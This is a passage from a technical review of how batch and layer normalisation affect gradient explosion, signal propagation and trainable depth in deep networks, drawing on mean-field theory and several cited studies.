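The covariance between the gradients of two unrelated batches decays at the same rate on the backward pass, while the squared gradients grow. For ReLU and large batches, the cosine similarity between the two gradients therefore halves with every layer further back (0.733/1.467 = ½), until only the random remainder from finite width is left. At least at the start of training, successive steps therefore push the early layers of a deep network in almost unrelated directions.

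Using stored averages at test time removes the differences between batches, but an untrained network remains chaotic because each layer still multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs by E[φ′²]/Var[φ].

### The limit of about 50 layers

To test whether exploding gradients limit training, Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 384 with different depths and batch sizes. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ times the batch size. After ten epochs of SGD on MNIST, networks deeper than about 50 layers had failed to train at every batch size.

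Batch size also affects the noise in the gradient, which could have confounded the result. A repeat of the experiment therefore used a fixed batch of 1,000 and computed the means and variances over smaller groups within it. Further repeats replaced SGD with RMSProp, and MNIST with 50 passes through CIFAR-10. The trainable region was nearly identical in all four experiments, and its boundary lay close to 16ξ.

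The theory gives the depth scale ξ but not the factor of 16, just as it did not give the factors in the 6ξc and 12ξ∇ of earlier studies. At a depth of 16ξ, squared gradients grow by a factor of e¹⁶, or about nine million, between the last layer and the first. The limit is also not universal. Zhang and colleagues trained plain 101-layer ReLU networks with batch normalisation on ImageNet, and these networks still learned at twice the supposed maximum depth, although with SGD they did far worse than the 50-layer version. This fits a gradual deterioration with depth better than a sharp cut-off at 50 layers.

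Making the activation function closer to linear increases ξ, and in further experiments the trainable depth grew as predicted. The title of *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) suggests that similar changes can increase trainable depth much more.

### Rescaling after the first step

Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained even though their gradients also explode. In a 30-layer ReLU network, the gradient at the first layer is about 300 times as large as at the last. Without normalisation, a learning rate suited to the last layer would probably be far too high for the first.

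Ioffe and Szegedy had already noted a property of batch normalisation that prevents this. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant does not change its normalised output, but it divides the gradient with respect to those weights by the same constant, so layers with larger weights get smaller gradients.

Suppose the first update to a layer's weights is r times as long as the weights, with r much larger than 1. After the step, the weights are about r times as long as before. If nothing else changes, the gradient is r times smaller, so the next update is about as long as the original weights were. Layers with very different initial gradients now receive updates of similar size.

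Yang and colleagues observed this rescaling by recording weights and gradients over the first ten steps. Before training, the weights had the same size in every layer and the gradients grew exponentially towards the input. After one step, the weights grew exponentially towards the input instead, and the gradients were roughly even across many layers. In VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, the ratio of gradient size to parameter size also became roughly equal across all layers after about ten passes through CIFAR-100.

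The same mechanism explains why deeper networks fail to train. If the first update makes a layer's weights r times longer, a later update as long as the original weights changes them by only a fraction 1/r. When r is a million, the weights barely change after the first update. They consist almost entirely of the gradient from the first batch, and the layers above receive whatever features those weights produce. Yang and colleagues measured gradients that vanish exponentially beyond a certain distance from the output, and saw this as the main reason, apart from numerical problems, why networks of more than 50 layers do not train.

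Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, studied how this scaling property affects a whole training run. They proved that with a fixed learning rate for the normalised weights, gradient descent still approaches a point of zero gradient, about as fast as with a well-tuned rate. This guarantee concerns the gradient's long-run size, so it doesn't rule out a network whose early layers have stopped changing.

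### The conjecture of singular values near 1

The theory contradicts a conjecture in the original batch normalisation paper. Ioffe and Szegedy conjectured that the method would bring the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1, so that gradients would keep their size. They assumed that the map from one layer's normalised values x̂ to the next layer's ẑ is linear, ẑ = Jx̂, and that the neurons within each layer are Gaussian and uncorrelated over the data. Both layers then have the identity as their covariance matrix, so JJᵀ = I and every singular value is 1.

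Normalisation fixes the total variance of a layer's output, but in the Hermite expansion of the nonlinearity, the components of degree two and above contribute more to the mean squared slope than to the variance. The mean squared singular value of the layer's Jacobian is therefore above 1, and is 1.467 for ReLU. Even in a linear network with a very large batch, where the mean square is 1, Gaussian weight matrices spread the individual singular values widely.

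Batch normalisation does not limit gradient size or stabilise gradient flow at initialisation in deep networks without residual connections. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that its precise effect on gradients needed further study, but the idea that normalisation keeps gradients stable has persisted. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) describes normalisation as a limit on gradient size that helps to ensure stable gradient flow in deep networks.

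### Smoother losses and larger learning rates

Two influential studies from 2018 attributed the success of batch normalisation to its good effect on gradients. Their findings are compatible with exploding gradients because the studies cover other settings.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the original explanation that batch normalisation helps by reducing internal covariate shift. They added random noise after each normalisation layer of a VGG network, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. They concluded that batch normalisation works by making the loss smoother, since the loss and its gradient varied much less along the direction of a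 gradient step than in the unnormalised network.

Their theorem compares a network with and without a single batch normalisation layer, at one moment in training. For one neuron with standard deviation σ over a batch of m examples, the squared gradient with normalisation is at most

(γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − ⟨1, g⟩²/m − ⟨ŷ, g⟩²/m)

where g is the vector of gradients without normalisation, one entry per example, 1 is a vector of ones, and ŷ holds the normalised outputs. The subtracted terms reduce the gradient, but the factor γ²/σ² can increase it. Santurkar and colleagues argue that σ tends to be large in practice. In a deep ReLU network with He initialisation and γ = 1, however, σ² is 1 − 1/π, and γ²/σ² is exactly 1.467. The bound therefore leaves room for the growth that Yang and colleagues found, and in a network with normalisation in every layer this factor recurs at each one.

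Their experiments also avoided the regime in which explosion matters. VGG networks have fewer than 20 layers, and the other test case was a 25-layer linear network trained on all 1,000 examples at once. For a linear network with this batch size, theory predicts that squared gradients grow by only 2.5 per cent over all 25 layers.

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, attributed most of the benefit of batch normalisation to larger learning rates. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation, it trained in 165 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1, but without it, the rate had to be reduced to 0.0001 and training took about 2,400 passes. At the smaller rate, the normalised network did no better than the unnormalised one.

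Bjorck and colleagues found that gradients at initialisation were almost two orders of magnitude larger without batch normalisation, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found. The residual connections in Bjorck and colleagues' networks account for part of the difference, since they change how signals and gradients accumulate with depth. Another part comes from what each study measured. Bjorck and colleagues measured the gradient for a weight, which is a sum over examples and image positions. Without batch normalisation, the sum of the terms' absolute values was only about twice the absolute value of their sum, so most of the terms had the same sign. With batch normalisation, this ratio was between 41 and 252, so the terms almost cancelled.

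We would expect this cancellation in a chaotic network. An untrained network that maps all inputs to nearly the same output makes the same mistake on nearly all of them, and Bjorck and colleagues found that their unnormalised network predicted one class for almost every image. The gradients for individual examples then add up to a large common component, which requires a lower learning rate. A network that separates its inputs has no such component, even if the gradient for each example is large.

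One normalisation layer is enough to remove the common component. Jacot and colleagues proved that batch normalisation after the last activation function reduces the constant part of the neural tangent kernel to the bias variance, whereas in the ordered phase this part grows in proportion to the number of examples. Bjorck and colleagues found that a single layer at the end of the residual network allowed learning rates of up to 0.03 and raised test accuracy to 90.1 per cent, achieving about two thirds of the gain from full batch normalisation. Much of the benefit is therefore available without the repeated normalisation that makes gradients explode.

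*Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization* (Wei, Stokes and Schwab, 2019) also used mean-field theory, but reached a more favourable conclusion than Yang and colleagues. It found that batch normalisation lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of the loss function's steepest curvature, and so permits larger learning rates. A large common component in the gradients would raise this eigenvalue, so batch normalisation may lower it by removing that component. The eigenvalue limits the learning rate for the network as a whole, whereas the explosion concerns how unevenly the gradient is spread over the layers. Wei and colleagues also found that networks with a smaller γ reached a lower loss in the same number of passes. The theory of exploding gradients also predicts an advantage for a smaller γ, which keeps an S-shaped activation function in its nearly linear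 range, where χ is close to 1.

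## Keeping batch normalisation while avoiding exploding gradients

A deep network with batch normalisation amplifies small differences, which keeps the examples in a batch apart on the forward pass but also makes gradients explode. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the explosion while still keeping the examples apart, and nearly all of them make the network closer to linear.

### Rank collapse without normalisation

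After many random layers without normalisation, the activations of all examples in a batch tend to lie close to a single line. This is called rank collapse, because the matrix with one column of activations per example approaches rank one. It happens in ReLU networks of any width, since correlations between inputs tend to 1. In linear networks with σw² = 1, it happens only at finite width, because a product of random matrices stretches one direction more than all others. With Gaussian weights and width N, the ratio of the product's second-largest singular value to its largest shrinks by a factor of e about every 2N layers.

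*Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the last hidden layer has rank one, the gradients for an output neuron's weights lie along the same line for every example. The direction of a gradient step then hardly depends on the input, however large the gradient is.

They prove that batch normalisation prevents the collapse in linear networks. Their measure of rank is

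r = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between neurons. If the activations spread equally over k directions, r equals k, and it never exceeds the true rank. With batch normalisation, the average of r over infinitely many layers is at least √((1 − α)N). The constant α was below 0.9 in their measurements for networks wider than ten neurons. For a width of 1,024, this guarantees a rank of about 10.

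The proof requires linearly independent inputs, symmetric weight distributions, normalisation without centring, and a unique long-run distribution of the activations. It also assumes a residual connection that carries most of the signal. In simulations with a million layers and widths from 8 to 256, the rank grew as √N even without the residual connection.

### From full rank to orthogonality

Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, proved a stronger result for batches much smaller than the width. Let G be the matrix of inner products between the B examples of a batch. The orthogonality gap V is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of G/tr(G) − I/B, which is zero when the examples are orthogonal and equally long. In a linear network with Gaussian weights and batch normalisation without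 centring, the expected gap after l layers is at most about

2(1 − 2a/3)ˡ + 3B/(a√N)

provided that the smallest singular value of the activations stays above a in every layer. The gap therefore decays exponentially with depth to a floor that depends on batch size and width.

The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. The squared singular values add up to 1, so a is at most 1/√B. For a batch of ten, this makes the second term at least 95/√N. Since V never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only for widths above about 10,000. The simulations support the form of the bound at much smaller widths, where the gap fell exponentially for about 20 layers and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to 1/√N.

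*On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width* extends the analysis to ReLU, tanh and other common activation functions, under the unproved assumption that the distribution of activations converges exponentially to a unique limit. With ReLU, the examples become orthogonal only after centring.

Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, separated the effect of normalisation from that of the activation function. They define the isometry of a batch as

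I(G) = det(G)^(1/B) / (tr(G)/B)

which is 1 for orthogonal examples of equal length and 0 for linearly dependent ones. If the examples have lengths aᵢ, rescaling them all to length 1 multiplies the isometry by at least 1 + Var(a)/mean(a)². The determinant measures the squared volume of the box that the examples span. For fixed angles and a fixed total squared length, this volume is largest when all edges are equally long. The proof makes no assumption about the weights, so the result also holds during and after training. A ten-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 agreed with it both before and after training.

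The theorem applies directly to layer normalisation, which rescales examples. Batch normalisation rescales neurons, so the corresponding result concerns the N×N matrix of inner products between neurons. If the batch is smaller than the width, this matrix is singular and the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which gives no information.

Layer normalisation also needs a nonlinear activation function to make examples orthogonal, because rescaling each example cannot change the angle between two of them. Joudaki and colleagues prove that at infinite width, the combination makes the matrix G approach the identity exponentially with depth. The large-batch correlation map from the previous section, f(c) = w₁c + w₂c² + …, shows why. For any nonlinear φ, this curve lies below the diagonal between 0 and 1, so every layer lowers a positive correlation. Because the curve meets the diagonal again at c = 1,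 its slope there, χ, must be greater than 1. In wide networks with large batches, the separation of examples and the explosion of gradients therefore have the same cause.

### Does rank explain the training benefit?

The correlation between rank and trainability is weak evidence, because the unnormalised networks in these studies also had vanishing gradients. In the 2020 study, ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer and no normalisation could hardly learn Fashion-MNIST beyond about 10 layers, while batch-normalised ones still trained well at 32. The initial weights were drawn uniformly between −1/√N and 1/√N, the PyTorch default. This gives σw² = 1/3 and χ = 1/6, deep in the ordered phase. The 2021 study initialised ReLU networks of 15 to 75 layers with Glorot and Bengio's rule, which gives χ = 1/2.

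Experiments that changed the rank directly are more informative. Daneshmand and colleagues shifted the uniform distribution of the initial weights to [0, 2/√N], which kept its variance but gave it a positive mean. Batch normalisation then preserved much less rank, and neither VGG19 nor the residual network ResNet-50 could fit CIFAR-10. They argue that the initialisation should not matter this much if batch normalisation worked only by smoothing the loss or tuning the learning rate. In another experiment, they used a few steps of gradient ascent to raise r in each layer of an unnormalised network before training. At large depths, these networks learned CIFAR-10 faster than batch-normalised ones.

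The 2021 study instead computed each layer's initial weights from the activations of a large batch, to make the examples more nearly orthogonal. This largely removed the slowdown with depth in fully connected ReLU networks. In convolutional networks, it sped up training at 80 layers but slowed it at 20. The method also resets the total size of the pre-activations in every layer, so part of its advantage over Glorot and Bengio's rule could come from correcting the signal size, which He initialisation does more simply.

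### Smaller γ and larger β

Yang and colleagues tested three ways of reducing gradient explosion in networks with Gaussian weights, including lowering the scale γ in tanh networks to keep the activation function nearly linear and raising the shift β in ReLU networks so that fewer pre-activations fall below zero. The large-batch formula for χ shows how much each change helps. The table uses erf, which is similar to tanh.

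| Activation function | Setting | χ | 16ξ, in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| erf | γ = 1 | 1.226 | 79 |
| erf | γ = 0.5 | 1.040 | 404 |
| ReLU | β = 0 | 1.467 | 42 |
| ReLU | β = 1 | 1.120 | 141 |
| ReLU | β = 2 | 1.018 | 909 |

For small γ, both erf and tanh give χ ≈ 1 + (4/3)γ⁴, so halving γ makes χ − 1 about 16 times smaller. On MNIST, the trainable depth increased as γ fell or β rose, closely matching the predicted limit.

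Finite batches set a limit to this improvement. With a batch of 64, even a linear network has a 16ξ of about 980 layers.

### A large ε

The constant ε in the denominator √(v + ε) is usually about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues raised it and found a sharp transition near ε = 1, where gradients stopped exploding and very deep networks could train. They observed this transition both in tanh networks and in ReLU networks with β = 2, which are nearly linear around their typical input.

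For large batches, the position of the transition follows from how the variance changes between layers. If a neuron's pre-activations have variance v, the activation function receives values with variance s = v/(v + ε). With σw² = 1 and an activation function whose slope is 1 at the centre, a small v becomes v/ε in the next layer. If ε is below 1, the variance grows until it settles at a positive value, where χ is the same as in a network with γ = √s and no ε. The network is still chaotic, but less so as ε approaches 1, because s then tends to zero. If ε is above 1, the variance shrinks to zero, χ equals 1/ε, and the network is in the ordered phase. For other weight variances, the transition is at ε = σw².

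A large ε therefore restores the edge of chaos by weakening the normalisation. Near the transition, v is much smaller than ε, so the layer divides every neuron by nearly the same constant. The network then behaves like an unnormalised one with weight variance σw²/ε near the corner (1, 0) of the tanh phase diagram. This also removes the finite-batch limit, since fluctuations in v hardly affect the denominator. However, the network's behaviour again depends on the scale of the weights.

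Smaller changes also helped an ordinary architecture. In VGG19 trained on CIFAR-100, raising ε or the initial value of β sped up learning, especially early in training.

### Orthogonal weights and linear layers

In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Alexandru Meterez and colleagues keep full normalisation and change the weights instead. Their network has linear layers, random orthogonal weight matrices, batch normalisation without centring, and a batch size equal to the width N. They prove that its gradients stay bounded at any depth.

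The proof tracks the isometry gap, −ln I, where I is the isometry of the batch. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix leaves the isometry unchanged, and the normalisation that follows never lowers it. Averaged over random orthogonal matrices, the gap shrinks exponentially with depth, and the number of layers needed to shrink it by a given factor grows at least as N². Once the examples are orthogonal, the N×N matrix of activations is orthogonal, and so is its product with the next weight matrix. The rows of this product already have length 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged.

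On the backward pass, the orthogonal weights preserve the gradient's length, so only normalisation can make it grow. The isometry gap limits the logarithm of this growth in each layer. Because the gap shrinks exponentially with depth, the sum of these limits over all layers is finite. Gradients do not vanish altogether, since a small rotation of the orthogonal batch passes through every later layer at its full size.

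The bound on the average logarithm of the gradient is proportional to N⁵, which is 10¹⁰ at a width of 100. The bound does not depend on depth, but it is too large to guarantee that gradients are small enough to use. The evidence that they are comes from experiments on CIFAR-10, where the first-layer gradient stayed about the same size as depth increased, whereas with Gaussian weights it grew exponentially.

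This result is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues that gradients explode even in linear networks, because that theorem assumes Gaussian weights and a width much larger than the batch. A Gaussian matrix gives the neurons' pre-activation vectors unequal lengths even when the examples are orthogonal, and in a linear network these differences cause the explosion. An orthogonal matrix makes the lengths equal, but only if the batch is as large as the width. With a small batch in a wide layer, a random orthogonal matrix acts almost like a Gaussian one, so the lengths differ again.

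The examples in the batch also have to be linearly independent. If one occurs twice, the two copies stay identical, but even a tiny change to one would cause later layers to push them towards orthogonality. In the experiments, gradients exploded exponentially for batches with repeated images. Yang and colleagues found chaos in a linear network that also had orthogonal weights, but its 64 examples lay in a plane and so were far from linearly independent.

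Real batches meet this condition only up to a certain size. In random batches from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the numerical rank was full or almost full up to 128 examples. At 256 examples, the average rank was 221 for CIFAR-10 and 250 for MNIST. At 512, it was 204 for CIFAR-10 and 318 for MNIST. Since the theorem ties the batch size to the width, these datasets do not reliably satisfy its conditions in networks with 256 or more neurons per layer.

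### Activation shaping

With an ordinary tanh or sine between the layers, gradients explode again even with orthogonal weights, because each nonlinear layer prevents the examples from becoming perfectly orthogonal. Meterez and colleagues therefore multiply the input of the activation function in layer l by a gain αₗ that decreases with depth. The gain has the same role as γ but differs between layers.

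To choose the gain αₗ for each layer l, they measured the growth per layer of the logarithm of the gradient in 1,000-layer networks with various constant gains α. This growth was proportional to a power of the gain, α^p. They let αₗ fall as l^(−k/p) with k > 1, so that the growth per layer falls as l^(−k) and its sum over all layers stays finite. The expansion χ ≈ 1 + (4/3)α⁴ suggests that p is about 4, so for tanh the gain should fall slightly faster than l^(−1/4).

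The experiments used networks of up to 1,000 layers with 100 neurons each, trained with ordinary SGD and a batch size of 100. Training accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended little on depth. The weight matrices in the middle of the 1,000-layer networks stayed nearly orthogonal throughout training, although their gradients were not negligible. The networks used standard batch normalisation with centring, whereas the theorem assumes no centring.

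### The cost in nonlinearity

For large batches, the slope of the whole network's correlation map at c = 1 is the product of its layers' χ values, because the map is the composition of the layers' maps. This product is the factor by which squared gradients grow from the last layer to the first. It is also the average degree of the function that the random network computes, just as χ is the average degree of a single activation function. For fifty ReLU layers, it is about 200 million. Gradients stay steady only if the average degree stays small, so each layer must become more nearly linear as the network gets deeper.

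Each remedy reduces this nonlinearity in a different way. A small γ weakens it equally in every layer. With β = 2, only about 2 per cent of pre-activations fall below zero, so a ReLU passes nearly all of them unchanged. A large ε makes the signals small. These effects apply at the start of training, and the network can regain nonlinearity as its weights, γ and β change.

Activation shaping leaves most of the nonlinearity in the early layers. If αₗ is l^(−0.3), for example, the gain at layer 1,000 is 0.13, and the nonlinear part of tanh contributes about 0.02 per cent of the variance of that layer's output. The purely linear network has no nonlinear activations, so at test time, when stored averages replace the batch statistics, it computes a linear function of its input. On all four image datasets, the linear networks were much less accurate than those with shaped tanh or sine, so the small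 amount of nonlinearity that shaping keeps is useful.

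## How layer normalisation moves the boundary

Layer normalisation normalises each example separately, so two signal sizes and one correlation again describe a pair of inputs. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* (Doshi, He and Gromov, 2021) derives χ for wide fully connected networks that normalise immediately before the activation function. Whether these networks are ordered or chaotic still depends on the weight and bias variances, but only through their ratio.

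### χ with normalised pre-activations

In a wide layer, the pre-activations of one example are Gaussian with mean zero and variance q. Layer normalisation divides them by √q, so the activation function always receives a standard Gaussian variable z. The signal size in the next layer is then

q = σw² E[φ(z)²] + σb²

which doesn't depend on the previous signal size. The signal therefore reaches its steady size after a single layer, however large the input is.

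Now take a small squared distance between two inputs. Normalisation divides it by q, the activation function multiplies it by E[φ′(z)²], and the weights multiply it by σw². Together these steps give

χ = σw² E[φ′(z)²] / (σw² E[φ(z)²] + σb²)

and squared gradients change by the same factor on the way back. Because the signal size is constant, χ is also the slope of the correlation map at c = 1 for every activation function. In an unnormalised ReLU network the two can differ.

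Setting χ = 1 gives the new boundary:

σb² = (E[φ′(z)²] − E[φ(z)²]) σw²

With layer normalisation, the boundary is a straight line through the origin. χ is largest when the bias variance is zero, where it equals E[φ′(z)²]/E[φ(z)²], and larger weights cannot raise it further. Large enough biases can still bring χ arbitrarily close to zero.

For erf, E[φ′²] is 0.569 and E[φ²] is 0.465, so the critical line is σb² ≈ 0.105σw² and χ never exceeds 1.226. The table compares networks with and without layer normalisation.

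| (σw², σb²) | q* without normalisation | χ without | χ with |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.637 | 1.226 |
| (1.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.882 | 1.039 |
| (1.360, 0.047) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.141 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.103 | 1.226 |
| (4, 0) | 2.5 | 1.53 | 1.226 |

Normalisation changes the size of the signal entering the activation function from q* to 1. If q* was below 1, the inputs to erf now extend further into its curved range and χ rises, whereas χ falls if q* was above 1. The old critical curve and the new critical line cross where q* = 1, at (1.76, 0.184).

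Layer normalisation moves the network at (1.2, 0.1) just across the boundary from order to chaos. The correlation between different inputs then settles at about 0.89, instead of rising to 1 as it does without normalisation.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation lengthens the depth scale ξ = 1/|ln χ|, even far from the critical line. For some of the networks in the table, ξ does rise, from 8 to 26 layers at (1.2, 0.1) and from 2.3 to 4.9 layers at (4, 0). But at (1.360, 0.047), on the old edge of chaos, it drops from infinity to 7.6 layers. Layer normalisation helps badly initialised networks most, and it can spoil an initialisation tuned for a network without it.

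Layer normalisation also removes the choice between different points on the edge. Along the new line, the activation function always receives a signal of size 1, so inputs merge at the same rate everywhere. For erf, the merging rate κ is 0.4, compared with 1/6 for the unnormalised network at q* = 0.5. After 100 layers on the line, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.97, compared with 0.94 for that unnormalised network. Initialising the scale γ below 1 restores the choice, because the activation function then receives a signal of size γ².

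### ReLU, GELU and the logistic sigmoid

For ReLU, E[φ′²] and E[φ²] are both ½, so

χ = σw² / (σw² + 2σb²)

Layer normalisation moves the critical line of a ReLU network to the axis σb² = 0, and no setting is chaotic. Every weight variance is therefore critical without biases, whereas an unnormalised network needs σw² = 2. But the correlation map is still the one for He initialisation, so the representations of different inputs become similar as quickly as they do in an unnormalised network with that initialisation. This agrees with the ImageNet experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which layer normalisation did not overcome the difficulty of training plain 101-layer ReLU networks with SGD.

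GELU gains more from normalisation, because fixing the signal size removes the instability that its steady signal otherwise has on part of the critical curve. Its critical line is then σb² ≈ 0.031σw², and χ is at most 1.072. The logistic sigmoid has no critical line because its outputs have a large positive mean, which makes E[φ²] much larger than E[φ′²] and keeps χ below about 0.15.

In *Proxy-Normalizing Activations to Match Batch Normalization while Removing Batch Dependence*, Labatie, Masters and colleagues (2021) describe the merging of inputs in terms of single channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons. They split a channel's mean square over a dataset into several parts, one of which is the square of its mean. Batch normalisation sets this part to zero in every channel. Layer normalisation fixes only the total mean square over all channels, so in deep layers the squared means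 can make up almost all of it, and each channel then gives nearly the same value for every image.

ReLU also acts as a linear function on such a channel if nearly all its values lie on the same side of zero, so further layers add little to what the network can compute. To prevent this, Labatie and colleagues normalise again after the activation function, using a proxy distribution in place of batch statistics. In their experiments, combining this step with layer or group normalisation performed as well as or better than batch normalisation.

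### Measuring χ with partial Jacobians

Many architectures have no closed formula for χ, so Doshi and colleagues developed a way to measure it. A partial Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of one layer's pre-activations with respect to those of an earlier layer. Its norm is

𝒥(l₀, l) = E[(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂zⱼˡ/∂zᵢˡ⁰)²]

where l₀ is the earlier layer, l is the later one, and the expectation runs over random initialisations. In a wide network, moving l one layer further multiplies this norm by χ. The norm between two neighbouring layers therefore equals χ, and two layers near the output give its steady value, since the signal has settled there. For a network of repeated blocks, the same measurement across one block gives the factor per block.

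Computing every derivative would take one backward pass for each neuron in the later layer. Hutchinson's estimator avoids this by using a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A single backward pass computes Jᵀv, where J is the partial Jacobian. The squared length of Jᵀv equals, on average, the sum of all squared derivatives, because the cross terms average to zero.

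With this method, Doshi and colleagues mapped χ over the weight and bias settings in networks with 50 layers of 500 neurons, using random Gaussian inputs and averaging each point over 100 initialisations. The measured boundaries agreed closely with the infinite-width lines. The measurement could hardly have detected the finite-width shift that Caesar calculated, because that shift applies to typical networks rather than averages. The shift is also tiny at this width, only about 0.01 in the weight variance for the unnormalised erf network on the edge.

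They also trained networks of this size on Fashion-MNIST for ten passes through the data, using SGD and a search over learning rates. With layer normalisation, erf networks still trained when the weight variance was varied over several orders of magnitude. This is because χ is at most 1.226, so the gradient grows by a factor of at most about 160 over 50 layers. In an unnormalised erf network with σw² = 100, χ is about 6.6, and the squared gradient would grow by a factor of about 10⁴¹ over the same depth.

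A further test applied kernel regression to 6,000 CIFAR-10 images. This method directly solves the training problem of an infinitely wide network. With a bias variance of 0.5, the greatest usable depth was about 28ξ. For ReLU with σw² = 2, for example, χ is 2/3, so the limit is 69 layers. The factor of 28 is much larger than the factors of 6 and 12 in earlier SGD experiments, probably because kernel regression is not limited to a fixed number of training steps.

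### Why batch normalisation has no critical line

A bias adds the same amount to a neuron's pre-activation for every example, and layer normalisation does not remove this shared component. The bias increases the signal size that the layer divides by, but adds nothing to the differences between examples. Larger biases therefore shrink these differences relative to the signal, and large enough biases bring χ below 1.

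Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's mean over the batch, which also removes the bias. In Doshi and colleagues' formula for χ, the divisor for layer normalisation is K(a,a), the signal size of example a. For batch normalisation with large batches, they replace it with K(a,a) − K(a,b), where b is any other example in the batch. Both terms contain σb², so it cancels, and the result is the large-batch rate, χ = E[φ′²]/Var[φ]. This formula contains neither the weight variance nor the bias variance, so tuning them does not change χ.

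For erf, whose outputs have mean zero, this rate is 1.226, the same as for layer normalisation without biases. For ReLU, the rate is 1.467 with batch normalisation and 1 with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean over neurons, but in a wide layer this mean is already zero before the activation function. The positive mean of the ReLU outputs gives each neuron in the next layer a random offset that is the same for every example, and only subtracting the mean over examples can remove it there.

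### Before or after the activation function

The NTK analysis of Jacot and colleagues seems to contradict these results. They proved that in infinitely wide networks, layer normalisation has no effect when applied before the activation function but pushes the network towards chaos when applied after it.

The two results agree because dividing by √q changes nothing in the set-up of Jacot and colleagues. With E[φ(z)²] = 1 and weight and bias variances of 1 − β² and β², the signal size is already 1 in every layer. Putting these values into the formula of Doshi and colleagues gives χ = (1 − β²) E[φ′(z)²], the same value as without normalisation. The result also holds during training, because in an infinitely wide network each neuron changes so little that the mean and variance over the layer keep their initial values.

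After the activation function, the mean over a wide layer is E[φ(z)] and the variance is Var[φ(z)], the same for every example. Layer normalisation there amounts to replacing φ with

(φ − E[φ(z)]) / √Var[φ(z)]

Jacot and colleagues call this nonlinearity normalisation. Both constants can be computed in advance, so it requires no statistics during training. It gives χ = (1 − β²) E[φ′²]/Var[φ]. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, E[φ′²]/Var[φ] is above 1 for any nonlinear φ, so the network is chaotic when the biases are small enough.

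For ReLU, χ is 1 − β² without normalisation and 1.467(1 − β²) with layer normalisation after the activation function. Normalisation therefore raises χ from 0.99 to 1.45 at β = 0.1, and from 0.75 to 1.10 at β = 0.5. The normalised network would return to the edge of chaos only if the biases supplied 1/π, almost a third, of the signal. Jacot and colleagues note that a common initialisation draws biases with a variance of about 1/N, where N is the width. With this initialisation, an unnormalised ReLU network of width 1,000 has χ ≈ 0.999, so it is formally in the ordered phase but has a depth scale of about 1,000 layers.

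When the signal size is not held at 1, placement matters in another way. Layer normalisation after the activation function makes the variance of the next pre-activations σw² + σb², which still grows with the weights. Doshi and colleagues obtain

χ = σw² E[φ′(h)²] / Var[φ(h)]

where h is Gaussian with mean zero and this variance. For ReLU, the boundary is again a straight line, σb² = 0.467σw². But for erf it is curved, and χ has no upper limit: it is 1.19 at (1.2, 0.1), 1.34 at (1.5, 0) and 1.77 at (4, 0), and for large weights it grows in proportion to σw. With an S-shaped function, only normalisation before the activation protects the network from weights that are too large.

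### Checkerboards in image generators

Jacot and colleagues tested nonlinearity normalisation on image generators built from deconvolutional layers, each of which enlarges the image by a factor called the stride. With a stride of 2, two output pixels share weights in the last layer only if the distance between them is divisible by 2, in the last two layers only if it is divisible by 4, and so on.

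This sharing favours checkerboard patterns. For smooth activation functions in the ordered phase, the normalised kernel between two pixels is at most

(1 − χᵛ⁺¹) / (1 − χᴸ)

where L is the number of layers and v is how many times the stride divides the distance (up to L − 1). With four layers and χ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.25 for neighbouring pixels, 0.5 for pixels two apart, 0.75 for pixels four apart and 1 for pixels eight apart. Whatever the two inputs are, the kernel falls short of this bound by at most a constant times (v + 1)χᵛ. It is therefore close to the bound when the stride divides the distance many times, and a training step moves pixels at these regular intervals together, in every image at once. In the chaotic phase the kernel between different pixels tends to zero, except where one input is a shifted copy of the other.

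The experiments used CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, to compare generators with ordinary ReLU, normalised ReLU, and ReLU with batch normalisation. All three also rescaled the inputs of border pixels, which have fewer connections, and lowered the learning rate of later layers, which would otherwise favour fine checkerboards. Even with these corrections, the ordinary ReLU generator collapsed to a checkerboard, while normalised ReLU produced good faces without batch normalisation.

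Because the corrections were the same throughout, the comparison isolates the effect of normalisation, although it relies on sample images rather than a measure of quality. It is less clear whether the network's phase explains the collapse. The experiments used β = 0.1, for which an ordinary ReLU has χ = 0.99, and over a few layers such a network behaves almost as if it were on the edge. The positive mean of the ReLU outputs is probably more important. This mean makes even opposite inputs positively correlated after one layer, and nonlinearity normalisation removes it.

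### Normalising in groups

Group normalisation divides the neurons of a layer into groups and normalises each group separately for each example. With a single group containing the whole layer, it is layer normalisation. In a convolutional network, each group can also be a single channel, normalised over the positions in the image, and the method is then called instance normalisation. The results of Doshi and colleagues apply unchanged to group normalisation as long as there are far fewer groups than neurons.

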